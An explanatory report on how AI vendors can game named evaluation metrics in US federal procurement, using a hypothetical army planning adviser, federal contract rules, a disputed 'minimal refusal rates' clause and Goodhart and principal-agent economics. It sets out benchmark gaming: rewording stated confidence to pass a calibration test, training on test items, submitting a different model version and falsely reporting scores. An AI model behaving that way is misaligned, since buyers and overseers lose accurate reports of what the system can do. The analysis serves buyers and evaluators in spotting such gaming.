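# Vendor optimization against named evaluation metrics in AI procurement

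## What it means to name a metric in an AI contract

A named metric is a specific benchmark, score or error measure that the buyer of an AI system makes a condition of award, acceptance or payment. The buyer writes the test and the required score into the purchase documents as a way to decide whether the product is good enough to pay for. The vendor then earns money by reaching that score, and building a better product is only one way to reach it.

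In a hypothetical purchase, an army headquarters wants an AI adviser for its planning staff. Officers will ask it how much weight a bridge can carry, how much fuel a brigade burns in a day or how far away a certain radar can detect targets, and some of its answers will be wrong. The staff want an adviser that admits what it does not know. That requirement would be hard to enforce, so the contracting officer, who has authority to sign and manage the contract, asks the technical staff for something measurable. They supply "ECE below 0.05 on benchmark X." Benchmark X is a public set of 1,000 planning questions with known answers. ECE, or expected calibration error, measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, so a lower score is better.

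### From solicitation to payment

The purchase starts with a solicitation, in which the buyer describes what it needs and how it will compare offers. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, US federal buyers of most commercial products need no factors beyond technical capability, price and past performance. The army can include the ECE line at this stage, so that each bidder reports its score on X and the army drops those that miss the required score. At award, the army chooses a bidder and the two sign a contract, which makes the number a promise about the product. The vendor then finishes the adviser and tenders it, meaning it presents the product as ready. The delivered product must pass an acceptance test before the army takes it and pays.

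Part 46 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* defines acceptance as the act by which an authorized official takes ownership of goods or approves services. After acceptance, the buyer has far fewer grounds for complaint. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (2026), the standard clause for fixed-price purchases of goods, acceptance is conclusive except for latent defects (those a reasonable inspection would miss), fraud, and gross mistakes that amount to fraud.

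Suppose the adviser scores 0.07. Under the Department of Energy's *Part 46* (2025), a copy of the same rewritten text, the contracting officer should not accept it as it stands, but ordinarily must let the vendor correct or replace it within the delivery schedule at no extra cost to the government. The officer may also accept a faulty product at a reduced price, after technical staff advise on whether it is safe and will work as intended. Giving the vendor a second chance makes sense for truck axles, but when the test is a fixed set of questions, a vendor that fails has learned something about the test before it retakes it.

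For commercial products, the vendor does the testing by default. Part 46 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) requires the government to rely on the vendor's existing quality assurance instead of running its own tests before the vendor offers the product for acceptance, unless inspection during production is customary in that market. The government keeps the right to test what it receives. Under the codified FAR's *12.402 Acceptance* (2026), officers must add other inspection procedures when a product's complexity or critical use calls for them, which would seem to fit a military adviser. The rewritten Part 12 lacks that passage, and virtually all agencies have adopted the rewritten text, according to the law firm Wiley's September 2026 alert, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition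 Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, a vendor with a satisfactory record may even release its own shipments by signing a statement that the goods passed every test the contract requires.

The army can also run the test itself. How much it can check then depends on how much of the training data the contract lets the government see. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, makes this point and suggests inviting bids at several levels of data sharing. Under Part 12, buyers of commercial software generally may not require technical information that the vendor does not customarily give the public, so an AI company that keeps its training data secret from everyone can usually keep it secret from the army.

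The remaining option is an outside laboratory, since Part 46 allows required testing at any facility acceptable to the government. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has set up a purchasing agreement through which defense buyers can hire vetted AI testing firms. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the office also gave Scale AI a one-year contract to develop ways of testing large language models.

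How a vendor can cheat depends on who runs the test. A vendor that runs X alone has the questions, the answers and the only record of the result. If the army runs X, the vendor can no longer invent a result, but it still has the questions because X is public. An outside tester with unpublished questions would prevent that, but the test would no longer be X.

### What the number measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Accuracy is the share of tasks a model gets right. If the adviser answers 780 of the 1,000 questions in X correctly, the accuracy is 78%.

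Honesty, unlike accuracy, depends on whether a model's answer matches what its internal state or its other answers indicate it believes. Suppose the adviser gives a bridge's limit as 30 tons whenever the question is phrased neutrally. Then an officer with a 40-ton vehicle asks in a way that shows a wish to cross, and the adviser answers 40. That answer is dishonest, even if 40 is correct. If the adviser had answered 30 every time and the true limit was 20, it would have been honest but inaccurate.

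Calibration is the agreement between an adviser's stated confidence and how often it is right. If an adviser is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. The army wanted an adviser that was honest about what it didn't know, and specified calibration on one set of questions. The two often go together, but a vendor can supply that calibration without the honesty.

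Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close paraphrases in a model's training data, by accident or design. X is on the public internet, where AI companies gather much of their training text, so contamination can be unintentional. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) treats a leaderboard score as valid only while the benchmark stays uncontaminated and hard enough to tell models apart.

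That leaves ECE itself, the most common measure of calibration according to *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). The tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence. For each group the tester finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In the form that *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses, with slightly different symbols:

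$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Here *B* is the number of groups, *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b*, and *N* is the total number of answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test for language models, uses ten groups of equal width. Three groups are enough to show the arithmetic for the adviser.

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
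|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 |
| 75% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 95% | 500 | 440 | 88% | 0.07 | 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.035 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.070, so the adviser fails. It is underconfident at low confidence levels and overconfident at high ones. But the army's one line doesn't specify the number of groups. If all 1,000 answers were put in a single group, the adviser would pass, because an average confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 78% give an ECE of 0.03.

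### How a vendor can respond

When people are rewarded for their score on a measure, it becomes a weaker guide to what it stands for. This is called the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the invented purchase, the effect would arise from how the vendor chooses to get the score from 0.070 to 0.05. If the contract fixes the score but doesn't limit how the vendor reaches it, the vendor has seven options, ranging from doing what the army hoped for to committing a crime.

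1. Real improvement. The engineers make the adviser better at separating what it knows from what it does not, and its calibration error falls on X and on the officers' own questions. The vendor has kept the contract in letter and in spirit.

2. Test-specific tuning, which means changes that improve the score on X by more than they improve the adviser. The vendor might train on questions with X's format and mix of subjects, or hunt for the prompt layout that suits X best. There is room to gain this way: El Filali and Bedar report that details as small as token spacing can shift a model's measured performance a great deal. None of it breaks the contract.

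3. Rewording confidence and nothing else. The vendor adds a step that turns 55% into 64%, 75% into 71% and 95% into 89%. Every group is now off by one point and ECE drops to 0.01, with the same 780 right answers. If the new figures also hold on the officers' questions, the army has gained something real at almost no cost. If they hold only on X, it has bought a cosmetic confidence statement, a figure that satisfies a test but carries little information about whether the answer is right. At the extreme, the adviser attaches 78% to every answer and scores an ECE of zero, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out for any constant equal to overall accuracy. All of these versions meet the contract.

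4. Picking the best of many variants. Suppose the vendor trains 20 versions, each with a long-run ECE of 0.06, and chance shifts each version's score on X independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will come out near 0.041 on average. It passes, and it is no better than the other 19. The vendor has delivered a product with the promised score, so this too is usually no breach.

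5. Training on the test items. This takes less memorizing than one might think. In the table, 60 of the answers at 95% confidence are wrong. If the adviser memorizes the correct answers to 35 of those questions, that group's accuracy rises to 95%, its gap vanishes, and ECE halves to 0.035. The officers' questions are not in X, so the adviser serves them no better than before. Here the contract's wording decides. Without a ban on training on X, and without a statement from the vendor that it did not do so, the army would struggle to show a breach. With either one, the same act becomes a broken promise or a false statement.

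6. Submitting a version other than the one sold. The vendor sends a slow, expensive model to the test and installs a cheaper one at headquarters. The ECE line covers the adviser the army receives, so a delivered version that would fail X breaks the contract, and deliberate substitution is fraud. Part 46 anticipates the physical equivalent: officials should examine goods that passed inspection elsewhere for possible substitution when they arrive. Software has a murkier case. A vendor that hosts the adviser online and updates it every few weeks will soon be running a version that nobody tested, without any intent to deceive. Whether that is a breach depends on whether the contract ties the score to one version or to the service for as long as it runs.

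7. False reporting. The vendor measures 0.070 and reports 0.04, or never runs the test. This breaks any contract. In the United States a knowingly false claim for payment is also a federal crime, and under the civil False Claims Act the government can recover triple damages.

Tuning, rewording, selection and undisclosed memorizing all escape the standard fixed-price clause for the same reason. The clause treats goods as nonconforming when they are defective in material or workmanship or otherwise fail the contract's requirements, and an adviser that scores 0.04 on X meets the only requirement the army wrote about confidence. If officers find months later that the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right two times in three, the exception for latent defects gives the army little help, because a lawyer would have trouble calling the adviser defective.

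The army has some basis for seeking disclosure. The same fixed-price clause requires the vendor to keep records of all inspections and their outcomes and to show them to the government. An army lawyer could argue that the 19 losing variants belong in those records, and the vendor would reply that they were development work. The clause dates from 1996, and its definition of supplies, which ranges from raw materials to end products, does not settle the question. The vendor must also disclose any earlier rejection when it submits a corrected product for acceptance, but a failure in its own laboratory does not count as a rejection.

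A warranty might cover more. Under Part 46, a warranty also covers the usefulness of a product's design if the government did not specify that design, and the army specified only a score. Before buying a warranty, officers must consider, among other factors, how hard it is to detect defects before acceptance, and here it is hard. But the vendor will charge for the added liability. The Pentagon's supplement to Part 46 also defines a warranty defect as a failure to meet the contract's requirements. To rely on the warranty, the army would probably have to write down what a useful adviser is, which it avoided doing by writing "ECE below 0.05."

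## What US contracts and procurement rules now ask AI vendors to score

US federal agencies must now require truthfulness in their contracts for large language models, but the rules don't specify a benchmark or a passing score. The requirement comes from *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. That December, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions for agencies in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which restates the order's two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle prohibits it from slanting its answers toward a political doctrine.

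Truth-seeking is close to what the army wanted from its planning adviser, but it combines honesty and accuracy, which a test has to measure separately. Vought does not specify whether a model that is honest but wrong counts as truthful. An agency that wants to score truth-seeking has to decide which property to measure, or let the vendor decide.

### Scores that vendors choose and report

M-26-04 has two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, agencies must request four things in every solicitation for a language model: an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card, which is the developer's own summary of its product. Vought notes that these cards often include benchmark scores, so an agency may receive scores without asking for specific ones.

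An agency that wants more assurance can ask for enhanced disclosure. The memo's examples include scores from the vendor's own evaluations of bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy, comparing ambiguous questions with straightforward ones. This is the only place the memo treats honesty as something to score. The vendor picks the benchmark, runs it and reports the result. Vought also suggests asking how the vendor tested for bias, but he doesn't suggest this for honesty, though an agency could still ask.

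Suppose the army requested an honesty score on these terms. The vendor could run ten public honesty tests and report the two on which its adviser beats the competition. Both scores would be accurate, but the army would learn little from them. The army could prevent this by naming the test in advance, but then the vendor would know what to train for.

Vought says agencies should make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. These requirements seem to cover the documents a vendor must supply. If so, a vendor can meet its obligation by reporting a poor honesty score, but reporting a false one would breach it and may lead to a False Claims Act suit. The pressure to score well comes from competition, because an agency may use the disclosures to compare bids if its solicitation lists them among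 the evaluation factors, and a higher honesty score can then win the contract.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter to its contracting officers with a model contract clause attached. Under the letter, solicitations should include minimum accuracy and performance thresholds, so whoever drafts the solicitation picks the test and the threshold, as the army did with benchmark X. The clause makes accepting the product and paying for it conditional on compliance with the two principles, not just on disclosure. A vendor that fails to fix a violation in the time allowed can lose payment, receive a bad performance record or have its contract terminated.

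The vendor still does most of the testing. It must check its compliance every year and keep records of the methods and results of its accuracy benchmarks in areas relevant to the government's use. The methods would help a technical reader spot an odd choice of test or prompt, but the vendor hands over the records only on request. For bias, the clause calls for "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites," which doesn't make clear who writes the questions. A vendor that supplies its own suite can tune the model to it before the government approves the suite.

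The letter does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run the national laboratories. The department also exempts national security systems, as OMB does.

### The Pentagon's criteria: objectivity and speed

That exemption probably covers the army's planning adviser. The Department of Energy says national security systems include those used for intelligence, military and nuclear security operations. A chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about leave and travel would probably fall under M-26-04, because the memo applies to the military departments' ordinary systems. Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to exempt systems where practicable, but doesn't require it.

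Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set separate criteria on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He gave CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, until April 9 to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion." The office does not appear to have published any by early December, though it may have written them for internal use.

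Objectivity benchmarks would be hard to write. Hegseth wanted to avoid models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with objectively truthful answers, but that standard gives test writers little guidance on military questions. R Street's *Tech leader* reproduces a comment from a critic who asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targeting priorities. A tester can look up a bridge's load limit, but experts disagree about whether a neighboring army will attack, so whoever writes the benchmark has to decide which answers count as objective. A vendor paid to score well would then optimize for that person's judgment.

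The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI allowed the companies to receive "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases," according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Sharing them has a good reason, because a company would struggle to build a useful military tool without examples of military work. The provision also doesn't show that the Pentagon actually shared any datasets. But if a company has trained on one, the Pentagon can no longer use it as a held-out test of that company's models.

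Hegseth also made speed a primary procurement criterion. CDAO must make vendors' latest models available to the military within 30 days of public release. The deadline has some justification, because an untested new model may be better than a tested old one, but it leaves little time for evaluation. If four suppliers each released a model every three months, the Pentagon would have to evaluate 16 models a year, or about one every three weeks. Each evaluation would have to fit in the same 30 days as security approval and installation. The easiest way to keep up would be to accept the scores that vendors publish at release.

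Automated testing could relieve some of that pressure, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit sought a platform for it in March (DefenseScoop, 2026). The strategy favors speed. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," and authorized a monthly board to waive requirements not set by statute. A delivery date is also much easier to verify than objectivity, which has no published test, so an official who must satisfy both criteria will probably give more attention to the date.

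In the strategy, Hegseth also told CDAO to create metrics for usage and mission impact, and to base decisions about future resources mainly on them. Rewarding usage may discourage honest answers, because officers might return more often to an AI adviser that always offers an answer than to one that sometimes responds "I don't know."

On October 20, John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy office, sent acquisition leaders three templates for applying the White House principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes them as a form for choosing which disclosures to request, solicitation text listing the documents vendors must provide, and language for the contract itself. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase and its level of risk. Harper mentions no objectivity benchmark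 or required score, so two offices buying the same model could ask for different evidence of its truthfulness.

Someone then has to judge that evidence. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's oversight of responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found that CDAO faced workforce and collaboration problems in this work, while the department reported 378 uses of AI as of February. That month, the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its 10 authorized positions, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. GAO recommended that CDAO address its staffing needs and define who does what in the forum where defense officials resolve such issues.

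Vacancies in an oversight office are only indirect evidence about testing, because the military services employ their own testers. The vacancies matter more here because Hegseth assigned both the objectivity benchmarks and the 30-day deliveries to CDAO.

### Tests that the government runs

The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts other agencies can order from, wanted the government to produce its own scores. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, gave the government the right to test an AI system at any time for truthfulness, bias, safety and anything else it chose. The government would use its own benchmarks and could keep them secret. The vendor had to provide an interface for automated testing of the version that government staff used. A vendor could not then report an invented result or submit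 a better model for testing, and it would struggle to memorize the questions.

GSA rewrote its proposed AI data-safeguarding clause twice. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the March draft with the June revision. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version, which took effect on October 19 and remains in force until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule.

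| | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
| Government testing | Own benchmarks, with no duty to disclose them | Own benchmarks, disclosed only if the government cites bias when acting against the vendor | Automated assessments on factors the government determines |
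| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

No version sets a passing score. The issued clause holds the vendor responsible mainly for effort, so a vendor with good records of its training and testing has a defense even if its model performs badly. The clause also contains the words "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory." A vendor could easily meet this wording by attaching a caveat to every answer. Officers would soon ignore caveats that appeared as often on right answers as on wrong ones, but it would be debatable whether the vendor had breached the contract.

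The vendor must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes the model's outputs less truthful. This partly addresses the problem of a hosted model changing after the government has tested it, but a vendor that measures truthfulness on only one familiar benchmark may not notice the decline.

Industry's main objection was that the contractor often does not own the model. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, explained that most contractors build on someone else's model or simply use it. They can document their own prompts and sample the outputs, but they have no access to the developer's training data or internal test methods, and they may learn of model changes only from published release notes. The coalition asked GSA to let such contractors pass along whatever documentation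 the developer makes available.

If GSA accepted that proposal in full, a reseller could give the government an honesty score that it did not produce and cannot explain. Vought acknowledged the difficulty in M-26-04, noting that companies closer to the developer can generally provide more information. But the coalition's argument is weaker for some tests than for others. A reseller could calculate expected calibration error itself, because that takes only questions, known answers and the model's stated confidence. It could also check whether the model changes its answer to please the user, but not whether the developer had trained on the test questions.

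*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the June draft and called it irrational to make a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how another company's probabilistic system behaves. Nvidia argued that publishers of open models, which may never handle government data, could not meet obligations passed down to them.

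Critics also disliked the standard's vagueness. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, collected responses to the final version. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" and said the changes showed how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government could still test for "unsolicited ideological content" without defining it. When the test is secret and the quality it measures is undefined, a vendor can do little to game it and can't know whether it will pass.

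### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

GSA's March draft also prohibited AI systems from refusing government requests because of the vendor's own policies. GSA dropped that provision in June. The Pentagon had meanwhile proposed a similar requirement to OpenAI, expressed as a rate.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version, labeled P00003, of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, a two-year deal worth up to $200 million. The document was obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Its deliverables included testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models," defined as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates."

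OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in any active contract between the department and OpenAI.

The Intercept had reasons to think otherwise. It had requested only final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate document that both parties signed on February 6, 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after OpenAI had been contacted for the story, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document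 was not the final version and promised the correct one, but did not say when it would come. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested the document might have been a draft but could not say why the department had released it.

Neither side gave The Intercept the full contract. A later update, from February 27, has the same heading for this deliverable, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason for some caution, though the lawyer's reversal does not depend on The Intercept's interpretation. OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon proposed the language, but it remains unproven whether OpenAI ever signed it.

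A behavioral rate like the one in the proposed definition means little without a test set. A refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of requests, and the published text specifies neither the requests nor the maximum rate. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests about targeting and none about logistics. If 100 of 1,000 test requests concern targeting and the rest concern logistics, its refusal rate is 6%. If 500 concern targeting, the rate is 30%. A vendor that chose the requests could bring the rate close to zero by including few about targeting.

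The definition also leaves open what counts as a refusal. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. But if a tester also counted "I don't know" as a refusal, a vendor could lower the refusal rate by making the model guess, even though OMB tells agencies to buy models that acknowledge uncertainty. A vendor could also lower the rate by replacing refusals with vague, unhelpful answers.

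The rules, drafts, comments and disputed contract include no federal honesty score, so they cannot show that a vendor has gamed one. To show that, an investigator would need a score that a vendor reported to an agency, the exact model version that was tested, and that version's results on comparable questions the vendor had never seen.

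## Economic theory of paying for a measured result

Economists studied pay for measured results long before language models were sold, and a buyer can use their theory to predict how vendors will respond to a federal honesty score before one exists. Under some conditions, a buyer gains by paying for a score that the vendor can partly fake, which is a less pessimistic conclusion than the popular version of Goodhart's law.

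### The origins of Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." In a typical case, officials notice that two economic quantities move together and try to control one by acting on the other, but the link then disappears, even if nobody cheats.

The social scientist Donald Campbell probably described this problem first. Versions of Campbell's law date to 1969, according to Wikipedia's *Goodhart's law*, which cites Jeff Rodamar. Campbell warned that heavy use of a number in social decisions corrupts the number and distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. His example, quoted by the website ModelThinkers, was school achievement tests. Once scores become the goal of teaching, they are a poorer guide to what students know, and the teaching suffers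 too. Similarly, an army that names benchmark X may get an ordinary adviser with a meaningless score, or a worse adviser than it would have got without naming X.

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, traces this wording to a 1997 paper in which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern discussed exam performance. Strathern dropped Goodhart's "tend to," which turned a tendency into a rule.

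### Four ways a score can lose its meaning

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy, such as a test score, breaks its statistical link to the goal. These mechanisms often occur together.

The simplest form is regressional Goodhart. A score is quality plus noise, so a buyer who picks the highest score is partly selecting for noise. If the army compares ten bidders on X and takes the top one, the winner probably had some good luck, and officers will find the adviser a little worse than its score implied. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. The effect is fairly mild, because in their model a high scorer is still likely to be good.

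Extremal Goodhart occurs when a buyer pushes the score into a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. A benchmark can also fail at the top of its range. Suppose 3% of the answers in X's answer key are wrong. Among advisers that score between 50% and 90%, a higher score still means a better adviser. But an adviser that is right about everything scores 97%, so an army that demands 99% will reject it in favor of one that has learned the key's mistakes.

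In causal Goodhart, the buyer's action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The army might notice that advisers which often express doubt make fewer serious mistakes, and then require advisers to express doubt in at least one answer in ten. Some doubt would then reflect the contract rather than the limits of the adviser's knowledge. This would ruin the measure even if the vendor followed the rule in good faith.

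Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. A vendor does much the same when it trains its model to score well on a metric because the contract pays for that score. Even without a contract, a company might tune its model to a popular benchmark because it expects future buyers to use the score to choose their shortlists.

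*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique of Garrabrant's earlier version of this list, objects that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what Goodhart described and that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful. Both objections are fair. Luck inflates the winner's score even if nobody responds to an incentive, and "adversarial" covers everything from prompt tuning to fraud. Arithmetic explains the effect of luck, but a buyer needs some economics to predict what a vendor will do on purpose.

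### How much luck can add

Take a vendor that trains 27 variants of its adviser, a realistic number for a large AI company. In the long run, each would answer 80% of questions correctly. On a test of *n* questions, the standard error is the typical amount by which luck moves a score away from the true accuracy *p*:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{1000}}\approx 0.0126$$

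The standard error is about 1.26 percentage points. If the 27 variants' errors are independent, the best variant will score about two standard errors too high on average, so the vendor can expect to report about 82.5%. Training more variants soon stops being worthwhile, because the best of 100 would gain only about 3.2 points.

In practice the errors are not independent, because all 27 variants answer the same 1,000 questions. If X contains many easy questions, all the scores rise, which doesn't help one variant beat another. Variants of one model also tend to fail on the same questions. The vendor can gain only from luck that the variants don't share. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1−ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 it halves, to about 1.3 points, and with 27 identical copies it is zero.

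Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing by score does some good. If true accuracy varied among the 27 variants as much as independent luck did, the winner would score about 3.6 points above the average variant, and its true accuracy would be about 1.8 points higher.

That result assumes that luck follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a huge amount. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the score further is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. A leaked answer key could create such a difference. It might raise a mediocre variant's score by 20 points, far more than luck could, so the top scorer among thousands of variants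 would probably be one that had trained on the key.

### Paying for one task and neglecting another

Economists analyze deliberate responses with a principal-agent model, in which a principal pays an agent for work that the principal can't fully observe. Here the army is the principal and the vendor is the agent. Older models usually gave the agent one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several and asked what happens when the principal can measure only some of them.

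Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a case of what would be called test contamination in AI. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to questions on the state's basic-skills tests to improve her own performance rating.

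Whether a bonus does harm depends on how the tasks interact. Suppose that the principal can measure task 1 without error and can't measure task 2 at all. If the agent does some of both, the best bonus rate for task 1 is

$$b=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

*B₁* and *B₂* are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task. *C₁₂* is how quickly the cost of further work on one task rises as the agent does more of the other. *C₂₂* is how quickly the cost of further work on task 2 rises as the agent does more of it. If the tasks compete for the agent's attention, *C₁₂* is positive, and the principal should pay a smaller bonus or none. If work on one makes the other easier, *C₁₂* is negative, and the principal should pay a larger bonus than for unrelated tasks.

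The planning adviser's engineers might find a better way for it to detect gaps in its knowledge, which would improve both its score on X and its answers to officers. If they instead spend the month studying X's question format, they will improve only the score.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a flat fee can beat any bonus. A homeowner wants careful work and timely completion but can write only the completion date into the contract. If the builder divides the same limited attention between care and speed, and careless work is worthless, a bonus for speed ruins the job by leading the builder to neglect care. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward punctuality, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers are better able to specify and check quality, commonly do. The proof assumes that the agent will do a fair amount of work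 for a flat fee. A builder who takes pride in the job may do so, but an AI company would need some other motive, such as keeping its commercial customers or winning the next contract.

When the principal can divide the work, Holmstrom and Milgrom would give one agent the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and give another agent the rest. For example, the army might pay one firm for a tool that looks up bridge limits, based on the tool's score, and pay another firm a flat fee for an adviser on questions that require judgment.

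The army also has to choose a suitable measure. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, uses work by the economist George Baker to explain why a measure that correlates closely with the goal can still be a bad one to pay for. A division's earnings and its company's stock price both rise in a boom, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's earnings may neglect investments that pay off later. What matters is whether the actions that raise the measure also raise the goal. Gibbons calls this alignment. With two possible actions whose costs are equal and separate, the efficient bonus rate is

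$$b^*=\frac{f_1g_1+f_2g_2}{g_1^2+g_2^2}$$

Here *f₁* and *f₂* are what each action adds to the goal, and *g₁* and *g₂* are what each adds to the measure. If the first action adds one unit to both the goal and the measure, and the second adds nothing to either, the rate is 1. If the second action instead adds one unit to the measure but still nothing to the goal, the rate falls to one half.

Large, expensive models tend to do well on benchmarks and also to be more useful, so X may correlate with usefulness across the whole market. A buyer could easily mistake this correlation for alignment, but it doesn't show that the next ten points a vendor gains on X will help an officer.

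### A worked example of quality and gaming

Let the adviser's score be *q* + *g*, where *q* is the points that come from real quality and *g* is the points that come from gaming. The vendor's cost is

$$\frac{q^2}{2}+\frac{g^2}{2k}$$

Each extra point, real or gamed, costs the vendor more than the last. Gaming is cheaper when *k* is higher. At *k* = 3, a given number of gamed points costs a third as much as the same number of real ones.

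Under a threshold contract, the army pays a fixed sum if the score reaches *T*. The vendor's cheapest mix is the one where the next point would cost the same from either source, which happens when *q* = *g*/*k*. Since the two must add up to *T*,

$$q=\frac{T}{1+k},\qquad g=\frac{kT}{1+k}$$

With a threshold of 80 and *k* = 3, the vendor supplies 20 points of quality and 60 points of gaming. This costs 800, compared with 3,200 for reaching 80 through quality alone. Raising the threshold to 100 adds 5 points of quality and 15 of gaming.

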